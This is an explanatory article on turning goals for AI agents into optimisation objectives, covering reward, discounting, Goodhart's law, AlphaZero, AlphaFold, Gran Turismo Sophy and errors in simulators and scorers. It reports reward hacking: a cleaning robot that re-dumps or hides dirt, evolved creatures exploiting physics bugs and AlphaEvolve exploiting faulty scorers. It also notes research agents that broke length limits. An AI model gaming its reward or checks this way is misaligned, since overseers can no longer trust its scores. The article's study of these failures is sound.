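# Specifying Objectives and Values for AI Agents as Optimisation Problems

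## What it means to give an agent an objective

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in response to what it observes, such as a program that plays Go, a robot that cleans floors, or a language model that writes and runs code. Engineers usually choose a quantity and let a learning algorithm search for behaviour that makes it large, rather than writing out what the agent should do in every situation. Specifying an objective means choosing that quantity. The method is dependable when the quantity is exactly what people want, as winning is in Go, but much less so when it is only a proxy, because the algorithm optimises only the quantity.

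### Agent, environment and reward

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) reduce the problem to three signals passed between an agent and its environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each time step the agent receives a description of the current state, s, and selects an action, a. One step later the environment returns a new state and a single number, the reward. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π, where π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters.

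Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including a robot's own motors and sensors. They also place the calculation of the reward there, reasoning that it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to alter. This is a mathematical stipulation, and it does not prevent a physical robot, or a program with access to its own scoring files, from interfering with the calculation.

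Sutton and Barto describe a robot that collects empty cans in an office. It observes whether its battery is high or low, and it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, recharge. Each can earns a reward of +1, and running out of battery and needing a rescue earns −3. If a search on a low battery drains it one time in five and otherwise brings in two cans on average, the expected reward is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1. If the designer raises the penalty to 30, the expected reward falls to 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 30 = −4.4, and the robot does better to recharge. The designer therefore has to judge how many cans it is worth giving up to avoid a rescue.

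### Return, discounting and J(π)

An agent that took the largest reward on offer at every step would often do badly, since a good move now can close off better ones later. Learning algorithms therefore aim at the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, such as one game or one trip through a maze. Where the interaction has no natural end the sum may be infinite, and the usual remedy is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

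G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

When the discount factor γ is 0, only the next reward counts. If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, the discounted total is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, justifies discounting as the mathematically simplest way to handle interactions of unbounded length.

The discount factor γ is part of the objective. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a robot in a maze receives +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and it shows no improvement however long it trains. The return is 1 whether the escape takes ten steps or ten thousand, so the objective gives the robot no reason to escape sooner. A reward of −1 for every step in the maze would provide one, as would discounting. With γ = 0.9, an escape on the tenth step is worth 0.39 and an escape on the twentieth is worth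 0.14.

Chance enters in the starting state, in the environment's responses and often in the policy's own choices, so one policy can produce many different returns. Their expected value is J(π):

J(π) = E[G | the agent follows π]

J gives every policy a score and so ranks all of them. Nobody observes J directly, but one can estimate it by running the policy a number of times and averaging the returns, as Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. Many learning algorithms repeatedly estimate J for one or more policies and use the estimates to pick new policies to try. Evolutionary methods do this in the plainest way. As Sutton and Barto describe in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their book, these methods run many fixed policies, keep those that obtained the most reward, make random variations of them and repeat.

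Other fields use different terms for nearly the same things. Control theory and motion planning minimise cost, which is the return with its sign reversed. Economics calls the value of an outcome its utility, so J is expected utility. Evolutionary computing uses the term fitness, often for the average over a fixed number of trials rather than the true expectation. These differences are mostly matters of habit, but fitness evaluates a finished individual, whereas an agent receives reward as it learns, and the two numbers can differ.

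### Intention, fitness and reward

People use "the objective" for three different things. The first is what the designer, or the people the agent affects, actually want. This is the true objective, written r*. The second is the fitness by which the designer, or an evolutionary algorithm, judges the finished agent, such as a benchmark score or the number of collisions per thousand miles. The third is the reward the agent learned from. A measurable quantity that somebody optimises in place of the true objective is a proxy, written r̂. The designer hopes for a policy with a high J under r*, but the learning algorithm looks for one with a high J under r̂.

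The designer of a chess program wants it to win, judges it by whether it wins and can reward it for winning, so the goal, the evaluation and the reward coincide, or very nearly. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding the program only for winning, because one that was also rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game.

Driving is a harder case. Knox and colleagues list progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's comfort and effects on everybody outside the car. Those with a stake include passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators, and their interests carry different weights in different places. "What the designer wants" is therefore a simplification, since people may have to settle a disagreement about r* before anyone can measure it. Knox and colleagues also found no research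 on how to measure how well a scoring function conforms to those people's interests. They report that, in practice, designers tend to train an agent, look at what it does and form an opinion.

A designer may also deliberately choose a reward that differs from the fitness measure, because much of the value of a drive becomes clear only at its end. If the learner gets no feedback until then, it is hard to work out which of several thousand actions mattered. The designer may even run an automatic search for the reward that yields the best fitness.

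### A cleaning robot in numbers

Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give an example of how this goes wrong. If success is measured by the amount of dirt cleaned up, a clever agent can bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up again. They add that we really want to measure how clean the floor is, but that this is harder than weighing dirt.

Suppose a room holds 10 units of dirt and an episode lasts 30 steps. In each step, the robot can pick up one unit, tip its whole bin back onto the floor, sweep two units under the rug, or wait. The reward is +1 for each unit picked up, with no discounting. The designer judges the finished robot by a photograph taken at step 30, and the robot's fitness is 10 minus the units of dirt visible in the photograph. The designer wants a room without loose dirt.

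| Policy | Return | Fitness | Loose dirt left in the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up everything, then wait | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Pick up everything, tip out the bin, repeat | 28 | 8 | 2 |
| Sweep everything under the rug, then wait | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The tipping robot spends 28 of its 30 steps picking up dirt and two emptying its bin. No policy can collect more reward in this room, so a learning algorithm that works perfectly will arrive at this one. This is called reward hacking, or specification gaming, which means scoring well on a proxy in a way that defeats what the proxy was meant to measure. The algorithm only has to try tipping the bin a few times and detect that more reward follows, which requires no malice and no understanding of the designer's wishes.

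Discounting does not fix the problem. With γ = 0.9, the honest robot's return falls to 6.5 and the tipping robot's to 9.1, so the gap narrows but the tipping robot still scores higher. A designer who tested the robot only in short episodes would also miss the problem. In a ten-step episode, the first two policies behave identically and the reward tracks cleaning perfectly. Tipping earns more reward only when episodes last twelve steps or more.

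The obvious repair, scoring the floor as Russell and Norvig suggest, ranks the honest robot above the tipping robot but can still reward hiding dirt. Suppose the reward is −1 at each step for every unit of dirt the camera can see. The honest robot then has a return of −45 and the tipping robot −154, but the robot that uses the rug hides everything in five steps and beats them both with −20. A fitness measure is a useful check on a reward only to the extent that its errors differ from the reward's. Here both now depend on the same camera, so the photograph at step 30 does not reveal the hidden dirt. The designer would have found it by lifting the rug.

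### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the general form of this problem: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was discussing monetary policy. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a central-banking blog, describes how central banks in the early 1970s tried to control inflation through the money supply. Each bank tended to target the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to the same account, the remark was a throwaway line, meant to be funny and based on limited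 observation.

The familiar wording came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997) discusses the audit of British universities, which used assessments of teaching and research as its measures, and draws on an earlier essay by Keith Hoskin.

Banks and universities contain people who know about the target and change their conduct to meet it. The cleaning robot has no such knowledge, so Goodhart's law must cover more than one mechanism. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes at least four. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes an expected pattern in which optimising the proxy at first improves the true objective, but past some point makes it worse. The paper finds this pattern common but by no means universal. Goodhart's law is better read as a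 warning about a tendency than as a theorem, and how fast the error grows depends on the proxy and on how hard one optimises it.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, saw early checkers programs learn to beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that before starting such a machine, people should be certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

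In the original, that line applies only to a machine that acts so fast and so irrevocably that nobody has the information to intervene before the action is complete, though people quote it as a demand for perfect objectives. The quality of the measure and the chance to correct the machine partly make up for each other, so a designer who can watch the robot for a morning and switch it off can use a rougher objective than one who cannot.

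### The designer's decisions

Giving an agent an objective therefore involves a series of decisions, and the designer of the cleaning robot faces all of them. The first is whether the job suits an optimiser or whether a fixed cleaning route would do. If it suits an optimiser, the robot will probably practise in a simulator, a program that predicts the results of the robot's actions, and another program will score its performance. The designer needs to test both programs before training starts, because a learning algorithm will exploit an error in the simulator's physics as readily as a gap in the reward. For some tasks the scorer can be a verifier, a program that decides whether an output meets a stated condition. A proof checker does this for proofs, but no verifier exists for whether a room is pleasant.

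The designer must next decide whether one number can express the trade-off between clean floors, quiet and unbroken vases, or whether some of these should be limits that the robot may not cross. The designer can write the reward by hand, search for it automatically using a fitness measure, or learn it from people's opinions of the robot's work. Whatever the method, the reward will be somewhat wrong, so the designer must also decide how much optimisation pressure to apply, meaning how far to let the search move from ordinary behaviour towards the highest-scoring behaviour. How far is safe depends on how accurate the reward is as a proxy for what people want. After training, somebody has to check whether the robot is hiding dirt under the rug. If the people who live in the house cannot say what they want in a form that any score captures, the designer needs a way to guide the robot without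 fixing a target in advance.

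## Deciding whether a problem suits an optimiser

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on predicting protein structures. His Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), gave three conditions that make a problem suitable for AI: a massive combinatorial search space, a clear objective function, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator, or both. This is a practitioner's rule of thumb, and the problems DeepMind had already solved fit it well.

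### What each condition contributes

A search space is combinatorial when each candidate combines many small choices, such as the moves of a game or the steps of a proof, so that every further choice multiplies the number of candidates. If the space is small, a computer can examine all of it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how chess programs do this for endings. They look up the best move in a table, worked out backwards from finished positions, that covers every position with six pieces or fewer and some with seven. The table contains no errors and needs no training. A learned policy is only approximate, so it is worth using where such a table would be too large to compute.

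The space also needs regularities that a model can learn. Suppose a vault has a random 30-digit code. There are 10³⁰ candidates, the objective is clear and a replica of the lock would be a perfect simulator. But a code with 29 correct digits fails just like one with none, so a failed attempt gives no hint about where to look next. By contrast, Hassabis points out that proteins fold within milliseconds despite having some 10³⁰⁰ conceivable shapes, and infers that something in the physics must guide them. A network might be able to learn that pattern.

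A search uses its objective to decide which of two candidates to keep. Without an objective, a network trained on recorded Go games can still imitate human players, but it has no basis for preferring a better move to a typical one. Hassabis asks only that the objective be clear. A designer must also ask whether the score is the goal or a proxy for it. For example, the amount of dirt a cleaning robot picks up is a clear objective, but the robot could raise its score by dumping the dirt and picking it up again.

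Data and simulators give an optimiser experience to learn from. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns board games, played 21 million games of Go against itself. Played continuously, one at a time, at an hour each, those games would take about 2,400 years. A learner can't get that much experience when each trial happens in the real world. In the University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis says that developing a drug takes ten years on average, so a learner that had to wait for the final result would get very few attempts.

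A simulator can also show the result of an action nobody has tried, unlike a data set, which contains only what somebody has recorded. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis says that a problem should ideally have both a data set and a simulator, and that a learned simulator may be enough where no exact one exists.

### Go and the AlphaZero loop

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The game has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, nobody found hand-written rules for evaluating these positions well, so programs had to learn to evaluate them. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo, whose training began with a database of earlier games, beat Lee Sedol, the holder of 18 world titles, by four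 games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi.

The rules of Go define winning, so the score is the goal. They also fix exactly which position follows from each move, which makes them a perfect simulator. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero the rules and very little else. The program used them to work out positions several moves ahead, to recognise the end of a game and to score it. Training runs as a loop:

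1. A neural network, whose parameters θ start at random values, takes in a position and produces two outputs. One is p, a probability for each possible move. The other is v, a forecast of the result between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win.
2. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations. Each follows one line of play from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried.
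3. The program counts how often the simulations chose each move. These shares form a new policy, π, and the program picks its move at random in proportion to them.
4. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
5. The training algorithm adjusts θ to bring v closer to z and p closer to π. The next games use the adjusted network.

The adjustment reduces a single number, the loss:

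l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Suppose the network forecasts v = 0.2 for a player who goes on to win (z = 1). The forecast error, (z − v)², is 0.64. Suppose it also gives three legal moves the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, while the 800 simulations choose those moves 80, 240 and 480 times. The policy π is then 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the mismatch term, −π·log p, is 1.73. It would fall to its minimum of 0.90 if the network's probabilities matched π. The remaining term, scaled by a small constant c, penalises very large parameters.

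Play improves because the simulations reveal consequences that the network's initial evaluation misses. Training then makes the network favour the moves found by search without searching, so the next search starts from a better network. The forecast v is a proxy for winning, but training keeps correcting it against the results of millions of finished games.

AlphaZero trained for 34 hours to play Go, using 5,000 specialised processors to generate games and another 64 to train the network. After eight hours, it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. The finished program won 60 of 100 games against a copy of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

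A policy trained on a perfect objective can still have weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes programs trained specifically to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. They won more than 97% of their games by leading KataGo into serious blunders, although they do not play Go well. Human experts can use the same method without a computer's help. Further training against the attack did not remove the weakness. The likely reason is that self-play estimates J(π) over the games the program plays against itself, and those games seldom contain the positions that the attack creates. The attackers' problem also met all of Hassabis's conditions, since beating KataGo is an exact objective and KataGo is always available as an opponent.

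### Protein structure: data in place of a simulator

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Hassabis suggests that the objective in a natural system might be to minimise its free energy, which is how physicists describe folding. But no physics simulator was fast and accurate enough to give a learner millions of practice runs. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, learned from examples instead. Over several decades, biologists had determined about 170,000 structures by experiment and collected them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

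The score measured how closely predictions agreed with those experiments. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) describes the main part of it. The training program lines up the predicted structure with the experimental one at each amino acid in turn, measures the distances between matching atoms, and averages them. It generally caps each distance at 10 ångströms (one ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), which limits the influence of regions that are far out of place.

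The fitness test was separate from the training score. In CASP, a competition held every two years since 1994, entrants predict protein structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published, so a program cannot succeed by memorising published ones. For the predictions to be useful to experimenters, their average error had to be below one ångström, about the width of an atom. AlphaFold 2 reached that accuracy in 2020.

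Agreement with experiment is a proxy, though a close one. An experimental structure is usually a still picture, often of a protein packed into a crystal, whereas proteins in a cell move and bind to one another. Hassabis describes AlphaFold 2's output as a static snapshot. He also says the known structures were "just about enough data", so the problem only narrowly met this condition. The same method might have failed on a similar problem with far fewer solved examples.

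### Proof search: a checker as the reward

Mathematics allows an exact score even when nobody knows the answer. Lean is a language for stating theorems and writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. An agent can receive a reward of 1 if Lean accepts a complete proof and 0 otherwise. Lean also reports what remains to be proved after each step, so it acts as both verifier and simulator.

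The weakness of this reward is that it is often zero. A nearly finished proof gets the same reward as nonsense, so an agent that never completes a proof learns almost nothing. The usual remedy is to start with statements easy enough for some attempts to succeed. This works because proofs share methods, so what the agent learns from easy theorems helps it prove harder ones. It would not work for guessing random codes, because finding one code does not help with finding another.

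In his conversation with Manyika, Hassabis describes how an AI system can take a problem stated in ordinary language, convert it into a formal language, and then revise its proof repeatedly until the proof is verifiably correct.

People can accept such a proof without trusting the system or following its reasoning. They still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, because a checker will also accept a valid proof of a wrongly stated theorem.

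Lean has no score for whether a theorem is worth proving. Hassabis told Manyika he thought solving a difficult problem was much easier for an AI than coming up with a conjecture as good as the 1859 Riemann hypothesis about how the prime numbers are distributed. He called asking the right question the hardest part of science.

### Gran Turismo Sophy: a clear objective with an unclear one attached

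Many practical problems meet the conditions only in part. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, *Nature*, 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy, a Sony AI agent that races cars in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo. The game served as the simulator, and for a car alone on the track the objective was clearly to minimise lap time. The agent's main reward was for progress along the track. This reward agrees closely with lap time, but the agent receives it at every step rather than only at the end of a lap. The designers added penalties for leaving the course and touching the walls. In time trials, Sophy was faster than the leading human players it faced.

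The reward for progress was not enough to make the agent try to win against other cars, because it learned to follow a fast opponent and collect the reward without risking a crash. The designers therefore added a reward for gaining on and passing other cars, with a matching penalty for losing ground to them.

Etiquette was harder to express. Racing drivers must not cause collisions, but some contact is normal in close racing, and human stewards decide who was to blame. Wurman and colleagues call these sportsmanship rules "important, but under-specified". They wrote separate penalties for any collision, for running into the back of a car, and for contact that was probably the agent's fault. No rule book says how large each penalty should be, so the designers had to use their judgement. If a penalty is too small, the agent gains by barging past other cars, and if it is too large, the agent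 gives way to any car that comes near.

In July 2021 a team of Sophy agents lost to four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers by 86 points to 70. After the designers revised the training, the agents won the return match in October by 104 to 52. The points measured speed and tactics, but human judges still had to decide whether Sophy had driven fairly.

### Six problems compared

| Problem | Large search space | Clear objective | Data or simulator | What the score leaves out |
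|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes, the rules define winning | Exact simulator | Nothing, if the aim is to win |
| Protein structure | Yes | Yes, agreement with experiment | About 170,000 known structures | Movement and behaviour in the cell |
| Proof search | Yes | Yes, Lean accepts or rejects | Exact simulator, plus libraries of proofs | Whether the theorem matters |
| Gran Turismo racing | Yes | In part: speed and position, but not etiquette | The game itself | Fair conduct |
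| Driving on public roads | Yes | In part: many measures, but no agreed weights | Plentiful recordings, imperfect simulators | Courtesy and effects on bystanders |
| Tutoring | Yes | Weak: test scores stand in for understanding | Records of lessons, but no accurate simulator of a pupil | Curiosity, confidence and what the pupil remembers years later |

The objective best separates the easy cases from the hard ones. The search space helps little because it is large in every row. Racing and road driving require similar control of a car, but only racing has a finishing order to use as the objective.

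Tutoring has a measurable outcome, but a test at the end of term gives one result per pupil after several months. A tutor that maximised test scores might also drill pupils on the kinds of question in the test. Some aims of teaching may have no agreed measure.

How well a problem meets the conditions also depends on how it is stated. Expert referees may need months to check a long proof in ordinary prose, but a computer can check it once somebody has translated it into Lean. A designer can sometimes make part of a job checkable in a similar way. For example, a program can check whether a tutor's worked solution to an equation is correct, though people still have to judge whether the explanation helped a particular child.

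### Progress on checkable and open-ended tasks

If a clear score matters this much, AI should improve faster on work that a program can check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has the most detailed recent estimate for such work. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the AI company Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. A version of the calculation that includes models from all developers gives 1.4.

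Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence also involves tasks with clear answers. It is uncertain how far the result extends to messier work, so the estimate covers only one side of the comparison.

Two weeks later, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported tests that included tasks requiring judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links the difference between judgement tasks and verifiable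 ones to reinforcement learning, which has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Part of the evidence comes from an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). They took the central questions of two unpublished research papers and gave each to an AI agent, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The researchers who wrote each paper then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

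The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial data sets. They had AI reviewers criticise their drafts through dozens of revisions, and responded mainly by adding caveats. A metric to optimise would not have helped much, because part of the work was deciding what evidence would settle the question.

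The experiment covered only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already chosen their own approach to the same question. The main runs used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat them with newer models. Some of the failures were unrelated to the missing score. Both agents broke strict limits on paper length and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent, and a simple program could have detected either problem. The difficulty of checking research therefore only partly explains the results, because the agents also managed long projects badly.

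A single round of experiments cannot show that the gap is growing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) offers some evidence that it is, based on the length of task an AI can complete with 80% reliability. Extrapolations from benchmarks put that length at 33 times what OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times what Google found. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Naam compares measurements with projections, so some of the discrepancy may come from poor extrapolation. But a designer who wants to use AI for work without a clear score should test it on that work, since strong results on checkable tasks may not carry over.

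## Testing the simulator and the scorer

A clear objective can still fail, because a learning algorithm works only with the numbers that the simulator and the scorer give it. If either program contains an error, the algorithm will optimise for that error too.

Ordinary software testing often misses such errors. Suppose a bug gives an undeserved top score to one candidate in a million. A programmer who tries a hundred candidates will almost certainly miss it. A search that tries ten million will find about ten such candidates and keep them because they score best.

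### Exploited physics

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of results that surprised researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. Several of these results came from faulty simulators.

Karl Sims tried to evolve swimming creatures made of connected blocks. His simulator used Euler's method, which advances time in small steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. This worked well for typical motion, but errors built up when parts moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

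A simulated weight on a frictionless spring shows why an agent can gain energy by twitching. The weight's energy should stay constant, but Euler's method multiplies it by 1 + (ωΔt)² at every step, where ω is the rate of oscillation and Δt is the length of the step. Over ten steps, the energy grows by 0.1% if ωΔt is 0.01, but more than ninefold if ωΔt is 0.5.

Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them out with a strong upward force. This made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

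In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with a score that favoured low stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which made him suspicious. Enormous braking forces were overflowing the computer's number format, and the simulator sometimes recorded them as zero, which gave the most violent landings perfect scores.

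Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the stories can't be used to estimate how often simulators fail in this way. They do suggest some easy tests. A designer can let an unpowered body move and check that it gains no energy, halve the time step and see whether the behaviour changes, and apply forces far larger than any sensible agent would use.

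### How small errors add up

A simulator without bugs is still only approximately right. The simulation lemma limits how much this can matter. Suppose the simulator and the world have the same rewards, between 0 and R. Let δ be the most by which they disagree about the probability of any result of a single action, in any state. Then for every policy π:

|J(π) in the simulator − J(π) in the world| ≤ γδR / (1 − γ)²

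*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the first proof to Kearns and Singh in 2002. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is squared for two reasons. One wrong prediction can make the agent lose all its future reward, which is worth at most R/(1 − γ). The simulator can also make such a prediction at every step, and roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps contribute significantly to the return. An error in the reward is less serious because it does not send the agent into the wrong state. If each reward is off by at most ε, the return changes by at most ε/(1 − γ).

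With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 100. The lemma allows an error of 9.9 if δ is 0.001 and 99 if δ is 0.01. The second bound is almost useless to the designer because it covers nearly the whole range of possible returns. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) points out that the original bound is loose and becomes vacuous at commonly used discount factors, and provides the tightest possible version.

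A walking robot shows how large the gap can get. It earns 1 for every step it stays upright, and in the simulator it never falls. In the real world it has a 0.1% chance of falling at each step and cannot get up again. The chance that it has fallen is 1% after ten steps, 9.5% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, its simulated return is 100 and its real return is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or about 91. If the chance of falling at each step is 1%, the real return drops to about 50. No simulator with the same δ could have a larger error in its return, because the two returns differ only after the simulated and real runs diverge, and here the real robot loses all the remaining reward when they do.

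Training can double the loss, since the simulator may overrate the policy that training selects and underrate a better one.

The lemma also depends on the largest error over all states and actions, which designers can seldom measure, though they usually know the average error on recorded data. For this situation, the survey gives a second version whose bound has one term for the model's error and another for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. Optimisation tends to increase the second term. Sims's simulator was accurate for ordinary swimming, but evolution moved the creatures towards motions that the simulator handled badly. A designer should therefore measure the simulator's error again in the states that the trained policy visits.

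### Domain randomisation and a real transfer

Domain randomisation trains a policy to tolerate errors in the simulator. At the start of each episode, the training program draws uncertain quantities, such as friction, mass or sensor delay, at random from a plausible range. The learner maximises its average return over many slightly different simulators. A robot trained only with a friction coefficient of 0.5 may come to depend on that value, whereas one trained with values from 0.3 to 0.7 has to find a gait that works across the range.

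A drawback of randomisation is that it often makes the policy more cautious, since the best gait for one floor may fail on another. It also covers only the quantities the designer thinks to vary. Varying the friction might not have stopped the soft robots from vibrating, because the collision error was present at every level of friction.

Degrave and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, used this approach on a fusion experiment. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds a hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. The policy continually adjusted the voltages of the magnet coils in response to measurements of the plasma. The team trained it entirely in a simulator, where they varied plasma properties they could not predict exactly, such as electrical resistance and pressure, and added sensor noise and power-supply delays. They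 also used penalties and ended episodes early to keep the policy away from conditions that the simulator modelled poorly.

The policy then controlled the real plasma without further training. Small errors had accumulated for the robot that could not get up, but they did not here, probably because the policy received new measurements at every step and could correct a drift before it grew.

### Exploited scorers in mathematics

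A mathematical search needs no model of the physical world, but its scoring program may still contain approximations. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for mathematical objects by evolving computer programs. A language model rewrites the better programs in a population, and a user-supplied evaluator runs the new ones and scores their output. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports results on 67 problems and describes a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search found loopholes in the scoring instead of genuine solutions.

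The first problem was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. The scorer estimated the overlap by numerical integration and accepted any function. The search always ended with a highly irregular function and an impossibly high score.

Such functions can receive falsely good scores when they vary between the points at which a program samples them. For example, sin²(10πx) is zero at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, so a program that samples only those points will estimate its average as 0 when the true average is ½. Georgiev and colleagues would now allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width, a restriction that had worked well on related problems. A step function is constant within each step, so one sample per step captures all its values.

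Another faulty scorer was used on a problem about graphs, which are sets of points with some pairs joined by edges. The problem asks how few triangles a graph can contain when a given share of its pairs are joined. Mathematicians already knew the answer, which forms a curve. AlphaEvolve had to trace this curve by proposing 100 graph-like objects, each giving one point on a chart of triangles against edges. The scorer joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, and a smaller area scored better. The search soon produced an area smaller than the one under the true curve, which is impossible for a valid answer.

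The mistake was to join the points with straight lines. A graph with half its pairs of vertices joined can have no triangles, while one with two-thirds joined must contain at least 22.2% of all possible triangles. A straight line between those two points gives 11.1% at the midpoint, but the true minimum there is 11.9%. The true curve bulges above the line, and the search had spaced its points so that the lines left out as much of the area under the curve as possible.

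Georgiev and colleagues repaired the scorer by using the facts that removing edges never creates triangles and adding edges creates only a limited number. Each proposed graph therefore sets a ceiling on the curve, with a horizontal line to the graph's left and a line of slope 3 to its right. The new scorer measured the area below all the ceilings. In the example, the ceiling at the midpoint is 22.2%, well above the truth. More graphs can lower it, but never below the true curve. An approximate score is much safer to optimise when, as here, its errors can only make a candidate look worse than it is. With this scorer, the search converged to the correct answer.

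Rounding causes similar trouble. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits, so a program may calculate 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ as 0. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast scorer they call "leaky", which used ordinary arithmetic, with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. For another problem, they had to use extended precision and exact fractions.

Elsewhere they restricted the candidates. In a problem about making several infinitely long cylinders touch one another, they required every contact to fall inside a box of side 100, so that rounding errors far away could not make nearly parallel cylinders appear to touch. Such limits can exclude genuine solutions. In a problem about points and lines, for example, they placed the points on a whole-number grid, although some arrangements cannot fit on one.

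### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

Lean checks each logical step of a proof without sampling or rounding, but it cannot check whether the formal statement matches what people intended.

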